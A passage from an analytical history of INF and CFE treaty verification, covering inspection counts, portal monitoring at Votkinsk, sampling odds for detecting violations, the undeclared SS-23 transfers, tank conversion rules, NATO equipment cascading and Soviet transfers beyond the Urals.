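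Teams of inspectors from several countries let their governments share one visit, which was especially useful when a site only had to admit one team at a time. They also made collusion harder, because an inspector from a distrustful country could report independently to his own government.

The VERITY database at first contained only the inspections made by NATO states. Most CFE states did not agree to enter theirs until June 1994, about halfway through the reduction period, according to the history's account of the treaty's results on the Federation of American Scientists site. No complete list exists of the inspections before that date, so no central record shows every item that inspectors confirmed in the first half of the reductions.

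### The American inspection record

OSIA did keep a full count of American inspections. In this table, "guest places" means individual American inspectors on teams led by other countries, whom the agency called "singletons". The years 1993 to 1995 run from mid-November to mid-November:

| Type | July–Nov. 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | Nov. 1995–March 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 5 | 49 | 47 | 41 | – |
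| Declared site | 43 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 31 |
| Challenge | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Guest places | 9 | 86 | 89 | 50 | 56 |
| Total | 58 | 153 | 153 | 106 | 94 |

The reduction inspections add up to 142, but the account of the four ambiguities refers to 110 missions. The history does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a single mission could include more than one inspection, since a team could go straight from one reduction site to another.

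From 1993 to 1995, the United States led 187 inspections, of which 137, or almost three-quarters, were of reductions. These inspections had no quota, so a state could make one whenever a site had a free place and it could pay for the journey. The United States also took guest places on its allies' teams, and between these and its own teams it had someone present at about 70 percent of reduction inspections.

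## Looking for weapons that were not declared

A state with 60 tanks could have declared 50, cut them up in front of witnesses and hidden the other ten. Both treaties therefore required states to list their holdings site by site, and inspectors could compare the lists with what they found. INF inspectors could visit only listed sites, while CFE inspectors could also ask to see undeclared sites.

### Checking the INF lists

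For 60 days from 1 July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's declared holdings in "baseline inspections". American teams made 114 inspections, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site. Together they counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the number eventually eliminated as 7,771, about 1 percent more than the teams had counted.

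Inspectors needed to know how large an object to look for. An American team led by Commander John Williams went to six Soviet elimination sites, picked one missile and one launcher of each type at random, and measured them. A Soviet team did the same in the United States. The two governments also agreed on the smallest stages and pieces of equipment that inspectors could search for. Inspectors could then look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold one of these.

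The timing of a visit made it hard to hide anything at a listed site. The host did not learn which site a team had chosen until at least four hours after the team landed. According to Richter, the host then had one hour to stop all movement of missiles and launchers out of the site, and nine hours to bring the team there. On arrival, inspectors could stand at the exits and check leaving vehicles. A host with a few illegal missiles at one base would have had about an hour to remove them, unless it cleared the base every time a team was on its way to the country.

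*Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reprints a 1993 US government list of irregularities in the inspection record. The Soviet data of summer 1988 had errors, two SS-12 missiles were still at a base in Saryozek after they should have left, and some SS-20s were briefly outside the boundaries of two launch sites. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributes most of this to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. Two missiles left behind out of 1,846 look more like poor bookkeeping than a hidden reserve.

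To close a base, a state had to remove the listed equipment, destroy the missiles' support structures, and end all related activity. The other side could then make a "closeout inspection". If it did not come within 60 days, the base counted as closed anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections* records that both sides inspected every closed site. American teams made 133 visits and Soviet teams made 31.

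A closed base could reopen, so each side could also make "short-notice inspections" of the other's listed sites, both active and closed. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. These inspections mattered most at bases the Soviet Union had converted from the SS-20 to the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar stages, but an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart.

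The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections* says that short-notice inspections were allowed only at sites on the INF list, and that former production plants were exempt. Inspectors had no right to visit an unlisted depot, even if it looked suspicious on a satellite photograph. Richter's description of the inspections as "anytime, anywhere" is therefore too generous.

### Watching the factory gates

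Closing bases would have achieved little if a factory had kept building missiles. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at Votkinsk and was still assembling the SS-25 there. According to Richter, the second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only a few centimetres. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its exits around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

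Under this "portal monitoring", the host had to send every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile through a single gate, with one road and one railway line. The inspectors never entered the plant, but they patrolled its fence, and sensors covered the other exits, of which there could be at most two. The host declared each large shipment in advance, and the inspectors measured it. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile canister opened and look inside.

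Because most canisters stayed shut, the Americans wanted to X-ray them. Their machine, CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the railcar passed through a shielded building. The Soviet Union used road and rail scales at Magna instead of X-rays.

American experts declared CargoScan ready in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the procedures for joint operation and the safety of the X-rays. According to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, but the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the problem.

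On the evening of 9 March, the plant's officials said they were taking the railcar away. Peterson recorded that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He asked them to open the canister, and they did. Two more missiles left the same day after only a manual inspection. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and delegations from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk adjusting the procedures. The machine was in use by the end of the month.

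The US government later listed the refusal as a violation of the treaty. Lifflander (2015), in The Moscow Times, describes it more mildly, as a disagreement over whether the machine was ready. The Soviet worry about the tapes is understandable, because they would have shown the inside of a missile that the Soviet Union was still deploying. The damage to verification was small, because only two missiles left the plant without being X-rayed or having their canisters opened, and the inspectors had still measured both from outside.

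Portal monitoring covered only one plant in each country, and it could not account for any missile that had left Votkinsk before July 1988.

### What a sample of CFE sites could find

The CFE states had too many bases for inspectors to visit them all. Each state listed its "objects of verification", units and facilities such as regiments, air wings, separate battalions, storage areas and training areas. It then had to accept a number of inspections equal to a set share of that list. A congressional report on the treaty, on the Federation of American Scientists site, gives the shares: 20 percent in the first 120 days, 10 percent in each of the three reduction years, 20 percent in the next 120 days, and 15 percent a year after that. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the share was lower during the reduction years because inspectors could also visit reduction sites without any quota.

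Basic probability gives a rough idea of what these shares could achieve. Suppose that a state has N sites, that k of them hold a violation, and that inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. The number of possible choices is C(N, n), which stands for the number of ways to pick n things out of N. The inspectors miss every violation only if all their picks fall among the N − k clean sites, which can happen in C(N − k, n) ways. Therefore:

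chance of missing every violation = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

With 100 sites, 5 violations and 10 visits, the chance of missing them all is about 58 percent, so the chance of detection is about 42 percent. The same calculation for the other CFE shares, again with 100 sites, gives:

| Sites visited | When this share applied | Detection if 1 site is in violation | If 5 are | If 10 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
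| 10 | Each reduction year | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 15 | Each year after the reductions | 15% | 56% | 82% |
| 20 | First 120 days, and 120 days after the reductions | 20% | 68% | 90% |

A state that cheated at one site would probably have escaped detection in any single year, but it also had to escape in later years. There were five rounds of inspections from the first 120 days to the end of the second 120-day period. If the violations stayed where they were and inspectors drew a new random sample each round, they would have had a 98 percent chance of catching at least one of five bad sites. With only one bad site, the chance would have been 53 percent.

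These figures are optimistic because they assume inspectors recognise every violation they reach. Under a ceiling, a violation at a single base usually means more tanks than the state declared there, and inspectors have to find and count them. If they noticed the surplus only half the time, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 42 percent to 23 percent. All the inspecting states also shared one quota, so a duplicated visit wasted part of it.

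Inspectors could use intelligence to choose which sites to visit, which could greatly improve their odds over choosing at random. If satellite photographs narrowed the search to 20 of the 100 sites, and all five violations were among them, ten visits within that group would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. If only three of the five were in the group, the chance would still be 89 percent.

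Inspectors who rely on intelligence may miss equipment if the owner knows what a satellite can detect and hides it where nothing looks unusual. A few random visits guard against this, because any site on the list could then be inspected. Neither method helps if the weapons are at a site that is not on the list. In the formula, k is then zero, and the inspectors find nothing even if they visit all N sites.

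### Arguments over fences

The sampling calculation also assumes that inspectors can see a whole site, but American teams often could not. During the three reduction years, they made 45 inspections of declared sites and 6 of undeclared areas, and recorded seven ambiguities, all concerning access, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists website. At reduction sites, where the owner wanted the inspectors to confirm its work, American teams recorded only four ambiguities in 110 missions.

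Disputes typically began with the site diagram that escorts gave the inspectors. At Marina Gorka in Belarus, on 1 April 1993, the escorts gave Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Fiser a diagram that left out parts of the military base, then refused to let his team into those parts. At Baranovichi that November, the diagram omitted areas that the Americans believed belonged to two missile brigades. Belarus argued that only the inspected state had the right to decide where a declared site ended. The Americans disagreed, citing the treaty's definition of a site.

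Czech escorts at Praslavice similarly argued that the fence around the inspected regiment marked the boundary, and that any fence farther out served another purpose. At Stryy in Ukraine, a storage area lay inside the base's outermost fence but beyond the wire where the Ukrainian diagram stopped. The most serious refusal was at Khmelnitskiy, also in Ukraine, where escorts kept the team away from three of the four battalions of the brigade it had come to inspect.

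This does not prove that the excluded areas held undeclared tanks. The owners may have wanted to protect missile units or other secrets, and the inspectors still counted hundreds of items at these bases. But if an owner can draw the boundary after learning which unit the inspectors want to see, it can hide its surplus weapons in the excluded area. A map exchanged in advance, with a boundary both sides had accepted, would have removed most of this freedom.

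### Challenge inspections

Under the CFE Treaty, a team could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of an area that the host had not declared. By Belarus's own reasoning, the missing parts of Marina Gorka were not in a declared site, so a team could have asked to see them this way.

Challenge inspections were scarce, however. They counted toward the same quota as other visits and could make up only 15 percent of it until 120 days after the reductions ended, and 23 percent afterwards. A state with 100 objects of verification faced ten inspections in a reduction year, of which one or perhaps two could be challenges. The host could also refuse a challenge inspection without that in itself being a breach, but it then had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no limited equipment.

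The right to challenge inspections was most useful for forces that ordinary inspections left out. On 5 April 1994, Fiser led a challenge inspection at Arkhangelsk in northern Russia, where coastal defence and naval aviation units were stationed. Naval forces were not objects of verification, so even a larger quota of ordinary inspections would not have brought inspectors there. These were among the forces whose equipment the Soviet Union had tried to exclude from the count.

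A challenge inspection depended on someone having a reason to suspect a particular place. It also could not take place east of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had moved much of its surplus before signing.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23 missiles, which were banned under the INF Treaty, and reported in October 1989 that it had finished destroying them. In March 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s. The United States had not known that East Germany had any.

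An East German news report prompted the American questions, according to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990). Soviet officials replied that they had sent missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. In his statement *The SS-23 Issue*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, recounts that local officials' early remarks suggested as many as 100 missiles and their later ones fewer than 50. The accepted figure is 72, or 24 for each country, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet declaration had therefore omitted almost a quarter of the 311 SS-23s now known to have existed.

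American inspectors had come close to these forces without learning of the missiles. On 21 July 1988, a team visited Hranice in Czechoslovakia to confirm that a Soviet SS-12 unit had left. A Czechoslovak army unit had taken over the barracks, and the inspectors randomly checked its vehicles, according to a newspaper report quoted in the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site. They found nothing the treaty covered. They had no right to visit other Czechoslovak bases, because the list contained only American and Soviet sites.

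The inspectors had compared declared sites with declared numbers, as the treaty required. More such visits would not have helped. Intelligence might have, but in 1988 the Pentagon publicly estimated only that the Soviet Union had "over 75" SS-23s. When Moscow declared 200 at signature and then raised the figure to 239, American analysts had no independent number to challenge it with. Hyde concluded that without the political changes in Eastern Europe, the United States would have stayed "totally in the dark". His evidence makes that hard to dispute, because the new governments in East Berlin and Prague supplied the information.

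A declaration of everything each state had built could have exposed the gap. The two states had listed only what they held on a particular date. If the Soviet Union had also had to report how many SS-23s its factories had produced and where each had gone, it would have had to disclose the transfers or falsify production records. Falsifying records is risky, because inspectors can compare them with serial numbers and other factory documents.

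The United States was partly responsible for the omission. According to a Senate report that Hafemeister quotes, American negotiators never asked about missiles supplied to allies. One reason was that they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing IAs.

#### How the two governments judged it

According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union maintained that it had broken no rule because it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty, and the three recipient countries were not parties. The treaty's wording supports this defence, since each party had promised to eliminate "its" missiles, and by December 1987 these missiles belonged to other states. The American government read several articles together as a ban on transfers, but only on those made after signature, so the date of transfer was decisive. An American official said in 1990 that East Germany dated its transfer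 to 1985.

The US government still found fault with Soviet conduct. President Bush sent Congress a report covering the case in February 1991, and a longer one followed that September. The second report concluded that the Soviet Union had "negotiated in bad faith" by hiding what amounted to a programme of cooperation with its allies. It also found a probable violation of the Elimination Protocol's rule on destroying re-entry vehicles, which the negotiators had written with the West German Pershings in mind.

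It was fair to call the second finding "probable", because it depended on whether the Soviet Union had kept nuclear re-entry vehicles for its allies' missiles. Soviet officials said the missiles were meant only for conventional warheads. Hyde noted that others had questioned this. The United States later persuaded the countries that held the missiles to destroy the connecting sections that would have let them carry nuclear warheads.

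Hyde accused the Soviet Union of hypocrisy because it had complained loudly about the West German Pershings while secretly arming its own allies. Hafemeister finds the case more confusing, because both superpowers had shared missiles with allies. This comparison is only partly convincing, since the Pershings were public knowledge and West Germany had publicly promised to scrap them.

Nobody had the power under the treaty to make the new owners destroy their SS-23s. Germany destroyed the last of the East German missiles in November 1991, and the Czech Republic finished in 1996. Slovakia and Bulgaria each had fewer than ten missiles left by 1997, but they resisted American pressure for years, citing cost, the environment and their own security. Slovakia had destroyed theirs by October 2000 and Bulgaria by October 2002. INF inspectors verified none of this destruction, and their right to inspect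 anything had expired by the time Bulgaria finished.

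## Conversion to civilian use instead of destruction

The CFE Treaty let a state convert a limited number of its declared surplus tanks and armoured combat vehicles into civilian machines, such as bulldozers, fire engines and cranes, instead of destroying them. The INF Treaty had no procedure for conversion, but the Soviet Union could still use the chassis of a missile launcher as a truck after cutting away the missile equipment.

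The Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion during the CFE negotiations, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*. It also had the most vehicles to dispose of. A converted vehicle had to leave the armed forces, but an air force could keep flying a disarmed trainer aircraft or helicopter.

### How many vehicles a state could convert

The copy of the Protocol on Reduction on the Federation of American Scientists site sets a cap for each class:

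- **Tanks:** 5.7 percent of the state's maximum level, and no more than 750.
- **Armoured combat vehicles:** 15 percent of the maximum level, and no more than 3,000.

A state could convert 150 vehicles even if the percentage came to fewer. The maximum level was the number of weapons a state had said it would keep, so its cap on conversions did not depend on how many weapons it had to remove.

The 5.7 percent figure was probably derived from the number of tanks the Soviet Union planned to keep. That number was 13,150, and 5.7 percent of it is 749.55, just under the upper limit of 750. The Soviet Union also planned to keep 20,000 armoured combat vehicles, and 15 percent of that is 3,000, exactly the upper limit for those vehicles.

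The holdings and maximum levels in Koulik and Kokoski give these results for the states with the most Soviet-designed equipment:

| State | Tanks to reduce | Tanks it could convert | Armoured combat vehicles to reduce | Armoured combat vehicles it could convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 7,575 | 749 | 9,890 | 3,000 |
| Germany | 2,834 | 237 | 5,474 | 516 |
| Romania | 1,476 | 150 | 1,003 | 315 |
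| Poland | 1,120 | 150 | 227 | 322 |
| Bulgaria | 670 | 150 | 204 | 300 |
| Hungary | 510 | 150 | 20 | 255 |
| Czechoslovakia | 362 | 150 | 488 | 307 |

Poland, Bulgaria and Hungary could have converted all the armoured combat vehicles they were required to reduce, if enough of their surplus belonged to the permitted types. The Soviet Union could convert about 30 percent of its surplus armoured combat vehicles but only 10 percent of its surplus tanks. Even if it had also used its full allowances for display, targets and accidents, it would have had to destroy about 6,170 tanks, or 81 percent of the surplus.

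### Which vehicles, and for what work

The Protocol allowed the conversion of six types of tank (the T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64, T-72 and the West German Leopard 1) and three types of armoured combat vehicle (the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64). The states could extend this list through the Joint Consultative Group without amending the treaty, and did so twice. The group added the PT-76, a light amphibious tank that the treaty classed as an armoured combat vehicle, on 12 October 1993 (Joint Consultative Group, 1993) and the wartime T-34 on 3 May 1994 (Joint Consultative Group, 1994).

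The Protocol also listed 14 permitted uses. Besides bulldozers, fire engines and cranes, they included towing vehicles, quarry vehicles, rock crushers, mobile power units, rescue vehicles, oil rig vehicles, vehicles for cleaning up oil and chemical spills, and tracked icebreakers.

Armies also use bulldozers, cranes and towing vehicles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* acknowledges that several of the listed machines could have military uses, but says the negotiators clearly understood that converted vehicles were for civilian use only. The Protocol made this a rule by barring converted vehicles from service with a state's conventional armed forces.

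### The first stage: disabling the weapon

When the treaty entered into force, each state told the others how many vehicles it planned to convert. In its usual notice 15 days before starting work, it also had to name the kind of civilian machine it intended to make.

To convert a tank, the crew first removed the turret and disabled the gun, as it did when destroying a tank by severing. It then cut away the top of the hull, from the sloping front plate back to the middle of the turret opening. The piece removed had to include at least the upper third of the front plate and a strip of side armour at least 200 millimetres deep, or 100 millimetres on the T-64 and T-72.

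This cut removed half of the rim on which the turret had turned. Destroying a tank by severing removed at least a third of the rim, so a converted tank was no easier to fit with a new turret than a destroyed one. But the crew left the final drive openings intact so that the converted tank could still move as a bulldozer.

On an armoured carrier, the crew cut off the roof of the troop compartment and the top 300 millimetres of its sides. The cut ran from the front plate to the engine bulkhead if the engine was at the back, as on the BTR-60, or from the bulkhead to the rear if the engine was at the front, as on the BMP-1. The crew also removed the BMP-1's turret and treated its gun the same way as a tank's.

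The procedure for the PT-76 resembled the one for tanks but was less demanding. The crew had to remove only 100 millimetres of side armour, and could cut the gun tube up to 500 millimetres from the breech ring or just cut a slot in it.

Other states could inspect this first stage under the usual rules for reduction sites. Once the crew had made the cuts and the owner had notified the other states, the vehicle counted as reduced, although it was not yet a bulldozer or a crane. The Soviet Union had argued for this rule because it wanted to be sure of meeting the 40-month deadline. Without the rule, a factory's delay in fitting cranes could have put a state in breach of the treaty.

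### The second stage: building the civilian machine

When the owner reported that the first cuts were complete, it had to say whether each vehicle would go to a reduction site for final conversion or to a storage site to wait. The owner also had to keep reporting each vehicle in the exchange of military data until its conversion was complete, even though the vehicle no longer counted toward the ceiling.

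Other states had no right to watch the final conversion. The Protocol does not explain why, but the inspectors had already seen the gun and armour cut, and they would have learned little more by watching mechanics fit a bulldozer blade.

Inspectors could examine the finished machine under the inspection rules on the Federation of American Scientists site. Each state had to accept up to ten of these visits a year, and a team could come only during the three days after the announced completion date. The inspectors could compare the machine's serial number, or their own mark, with the record made before the first cut.

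Ten inspections a year might not have covered a large programme. If the Soviet Union had converted its full allowance of about 3,750 vehicles in batches of 30, it would have finished 125 batches. The other states could have insisted on only about 53 inspections in the 64 months allowed for the work. A state could therefore have avoided inspection of most batches by keeping them small, although it would not have known in advance which ones would be inspected.

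The *CFE Treaty* gave states until the end of the 40-month reduction period, in November 1995, to finish converting tanks, and 64 months to finish converting armoured combat vehicles. The right to inspect the results also ended at month 64, 24 months after the reduction period, so inspectors had little or no time to check vehicles finished at the last moment.

### If the owner changed its mind

If a state made the first cuts to a vehicle and then found no demand for the bulldozer it was meant to become, it had to destroy the vehicle by one of the ordinary procedures before the conversion deadline. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* particularly stresses this duty. This duty and continued reporting kept the owner responsible for each partly cut vehicle until the vehicle was converted or destroyed.

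The rule also let states postpone some of the work. A state could make the first cuts on a carrier in 1995, count it as reduced, and then abandon the conversion and destroy the carrier in 1997. The Soviet Union could have gained up to two more years to finish 3,000 of its 9,890 surplus vehicles. States had less room to delay with tanks. A partly cut tank could count toward the interim targets of 25 and 60 percent, but the owner had to finish the work by month 40.

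### How many states converted, and whether it paid

The main published totals do not show how many vehicles states converted or which states did so. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says that the CFE states "scrapped or converted to non-military use" some 50,000 items in 1992–95, but it does not separate the two. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) gives a total of 47,424 reductions by November 1995, divided by class of weapon but not by method. *Residual Levels*, a section of the official OSIA history, lists the fall in each country's holdings, but these figures include equipment that countries withdrew or exported.

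Under their caps and liabilities, the seven states in the table could have converted at most about 6,300 vehicles, or 13 percent of Wallner's total. The real number was probably well below this, since reaching it would have required every state to want the maximum. There was some interest in conversion, because the JCG would hardly have added the PT-76 and the T-34 if no state had wanted to convert them.

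Indirect evidence suggests that conversion was not profitable on a large scale. In June 1991, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, among other equipment, that it had moved east of the Urals. These tanks were outside the treaty area, so the Protocol's caps did not apply to them. Russia still told the other states in late 1995 that it could not finish in time because of the expense, according to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, another section of the OSIA history. If converted tanks had been worth more than they cost to convert, Russia could have sold thousands of them to cover the expense.

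Conversion also had drawbacks compared with scrapping, which let a state sell the steel and keep the engine and gearbox as spares. Converting a tank used up those parts, and the owner had to pay for the new equipment and find a buyer. An old tank engine burns a lot of fuel, which would have put off buyers who could afford an ordinary bulldozer.

### The SS-20 launcher as a truck

The INF Treaty dealt with civilian reuse much more simply. After a Soviet crew had cut off an SS-20 launcher's missile equipment and shortened its chassis, the elimination steps in the protocol, as posted by the Federation of American Scientists, set no conditions on the remaining truck. They did not require the Soviet Union to name a civilian purpose, report where the truck went, or show it to inspectors again.

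Some older vehicles had even less removed. The transporter for the SS-4 missile kept its whole chassis, and the crew cut off only the mountings and supports for the missile and its erector. American launchers had their chassis cut in two, so they could not be converted into trucks.

| | SS-20 launcher | CFE tank |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on number | None | 5.7 percent of the maximum level, or 150 |
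| Permitted uses | Not specified | 14 listed uses |
| When it left the count | After all the cuts | After the first-stage cuts |
| Later reporting | None | Until final conversion |
| Inspection of the finished vehicle | None | Up to ten visits a year to each state |

The looser INF rule was reasonable because a rebuilt launcher would have had no lawful missile to fire. The Soviet Union was also still deploying the road-mobile SS-25, so it could get heavy missile trucks without rebuilding old ones. A restored T-55, by contrast, could have joined thousands of lawful tanks and used the same ammunition, crews and workshops.

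### Could a converted vehicle go back to war?

To restore a converted T-55, a workshop would have had to install a new turret and gun, rebuild the front of the hull, and machine a new rim for the turret. That is nearly as much work as repairing a tank destroyed by severing. The converted tank could still drive, but this gave a cheat little extra advantage, because the owner of a destroyed tank could keep its engine too.

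States at war will sometimes repair equipment that looks worthless in peacetime. Euromaidan Press' *Russia revived “previously unrecoverable” engines to restore 5,100 Cold War tanks* (2026) reports that Russia returned about 1,000 T-72A tanks from long-term storage after two plants rebuilt engines once written off. But those tanks had not been converted and their hulls had not been cut open, so their recovery is weak evidence of how easily a workshop could restore a converted tank.

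Personnel carriers were easier to restore because they need no large gun and mainly move soldiers behind armour. A workshop could have welded new plates over the troop compartment without machining anything as precise as a turret rim. An army in a hurry might have left the compartment open, since the first version of the BTR-60 had no roof.

The possible gain from cheating was also larger for carriers than for tanks. If the Soviet Union had secretly restored all the tanks it was allowed to convert, the Eastern group would have exceeded its ceiling of 20,000 by less than 4 percent. Restoring 3,000 armoured combat vehicles would have put the group 10 percent over its ceiling of 30,000. Inspectors visiting army bases would have had a fair chance of noticing restored vehicles of either type, because the welds would have been long and visible.

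Conversion carried this risk, but it made the treaty easier for the Soviet Union to accept. Wallner points out that the high cost of destruction encouraged states to export their weapons instead. Conversion gave owners a reason to keep surplus vehicles at home, and a tank turned into a crane could no longer be used in a war abroad.

Conversion required more paperwork than destruction and left a longer period of uncertainty. Once inspectors had confirmed that a tank was cut up, other governments no longer had to track it. They had to track a partly converted carrier for up to five years, and could see the result only if they inspected it within three days of completion. These drawbacks were minor for tanks, because few were involved and the first cuts largely disabled them. The rules for carriers were harder to justify, because they allowed a higher percentage to be converted and set a later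 deadline, although carriers were easier to restore.

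## Equipment moved instead of destroyed

A state could meet its ceiling without destroying its surplus tanks or cutting them open to convert them to civilian use. It could give them to an ally, or send them out of the treaty area early enough. Four NATO members gave equipment to allies, a practice known as "cascading". The Soviet Union moved almost 14 times as many weapons out of the area as NATO cascaded.

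### Cascading within NATO

When the United States signed the CFE Treaty, it had 5,904 tanks in the treaty area and a ceiling of 4,006, so it had to reduce its holdings by 1,898. Many of its tanks were M60s, which were newer than many of the tanks Greece, Turkey and Spain owned. If each country had destroyed its own surplus, the United States would have destroyed M60s while these allies kept tanks from the early 1950s. Koulik and Kokoski recount that in December 1990 NATO's defence ministers approved a plan to pass the better equipment to allies, who would destroy older equipment at their own expense.

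According to GAO, a state could lower its liability by transferring equipment to another member of its group if the recipient reported a matching increase in its holdings or liability. Spain, for example, had 854 tanks and a ceiling of 794, so it had to reduce its tanks by 60. After it received 311 American tanks, it had to reduce them by 371, and the American liability fell by 311. Spain could then scrap its oldest tanks and keep the American M60s.

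The OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site lists the transfers. In this table, the last two columns show each recipient's tank liability, calculated from the holdings and ceilings in Koulik and Kokoski:

| Recipient | Donors | Tanks received | Armoured combat vehicles received | Artillery received | Tanks to reduce before | Tanks to reduce after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
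| Turkey | United States, Germany, Italy | 1,017 | 534 | 203 | 28 | 1,045 |
| Greece | United States, Germany, Netherlands | 840 | 350 | 255 | 144 | 984 |
| Spain | United States | 311 | 100 | 24 | 60 | 371 |
| Denmark | Germany | 110 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 176 |
| Norway | United States, Germany | 92 | 136 | 0 | 35 | 127 |
| Portugal | United States, Germany, Netherlands | 80 | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 | 333 | 2,703 |

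The United States gave 1,994 of the tanks, Germany 287 and the Netherlands 169. Italy gave only 97 armoured vehicles.

Only Portugal had room for more tanks under its ceiling. If the other recipients' ceilings and earlier holdings stayed the same, they had to reduce 2,370 other tanks because of the 2,450 transfers, so NATO as a whole avoided very little destruction. It could avoid much more with armoured combat vehicles. Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal were far enough below their ceilings to absorb every vehicle they received, and only Norway went over, by 57. NATO could therefore move 1,274 armoured vehicles and destroy only about 57 in exchange. For artillery, it could move 482 pieces but had to destroy about 401 in exchange.

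GAO reports that recipients were to destroy older equipment but does not list the types. The tanks were most likely M-47s and early M-48s, American designs from the early 1950s. All NATO states had met their reduction goals by November 1995, so the recipients must have disposed of their surplus somehow.

Wallner writes that Germany met a "substantial part" of its required reductions by selling or giving weapons to allies. The 855 items it cascaded were only about 8 percent of those reductions, so he may have been counting other deals too.

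American law let the president give the weapons away (Justia, *2020 US Code*, 2020) but required him to preserve the military balance in the Eastern Mediterranean, where Greece and Turkey were rivals (PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 22, §2799b*). Greece received 72 American tanks for every 100 that went to Turkey.

NATO was using a disarmament treaty to modernise its armies, and an Eastern critic could have objected to this. But the treaty capped the number of weapons, not their quality, and the Eastern states had the same right to transfer equipment within their group. Cascading also kept every transferred tank on some state's list. Inspectors could look for it at its new base and could watch the recipient destroy an older one.

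### The 639 tanks at Buccino and Germersheim

The American figures seem inconsistent. The United States had to reduce 1,898 tanks, yet it gave away 1,994 and destroyed another 639, 735 more than necessary. The OSIA history says that the transfers and destruction together brought the country down to its ceiling, but the transfers alone took it 96 tanks below that.

The United States destroyed the others, which were 632 M-47s at Buccino in Italy and seven more tanks at Germersheim in Germany. According to GAO, the Defense Department wanted to get rid of the old tanks in Italy and had already hired a contractor. Government lawyers then warned that, under an obscure reading of the treaty, the United States had to destroy nearly 500 tanks by November 1993, however many it gave away. That is about a quarter of 1,898, the share due at the first deadline.

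GAO does not name the clause behind this warning. Article VIII is a likely candidate, because it let states reach their ceilings "only" by the listed methods of reduction, and giving a tank to an ally was not one of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, a commentary that also covers Article VIII, stresses the word "only".

The Defense Department paid the contractor about $1 million extra, or about $1,600 a tank, to finish two months sooner and meet the deadline. No other state had ever argued for this reading of the treaty, which contradicted NATO's official one, and several states would probably have been in breach if it had applied to everyone. GAO considered the surcharge avoidable, but it was modest for a government that was holding others to the treaty's exact wording.

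### The move beyond the Urals

Between January 1989 and the signing of the treaty in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. The Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives their uses:

| Use in the east | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued to military units | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 |
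| Put in storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 |
| Kept for replacement and repair | – | – | 7,000 |
| Total | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |

If this equipment had still been in Europe when the states signed, the Eastern group would have had to reduce about 92,000 items instead of 34,665. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written just before the signing, complained that the Soviet Union would now destroy less than half of the roughly 80,000 major weapons NATO had expected.

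Moving the equipment broke no rule because the treaty did not yet exist. According to *Reduction Years*, some governments nevertheless called it a circumvention and feared that the Soviet Union could quickly bring the weapons back.

Soviet officials attributed the move to previously announced cuts, the withdrawal from Eastern Europe and a new defensive doctrine. The army did have to move its tanks out of countries such as Hungary, but it could have kept them west of the Urals, where they would have counted under the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave a fuller defence in a letter to Baker in late 1990, which Koulik and Kokoski summarise. He wrote that of 20,000 tanks due to leave the treaty area, the Soviet Union had already destroyed, converted or exported 4,000 and would destroy or convert another 8,000. The remaining 8,000 would replace ageing tanks in the Far East, which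 the Soviet Union would then destroy.

Some American officials were less worried than the critics and told reporters that moving the weapons behind the Urals was in itself "an important step for stability", even if the Soviet Union kept them in service. Much of the equipment stood in the open, where satellites could count it, and would reportedly have needed at least two years of work to return to peak condition.

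*Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* also reports a complaint that no other state had moved its weapons away. Koulik and Kokoski contradict this, reporting that the United States had sent about 14 percent of its tanks in Europe to Egypt and several other countries, which it would otherwise have had to destroy. That was probably somewhat under 1,000 tanks, far fewer than the 16,400, but they too were moved instead of destroyed.

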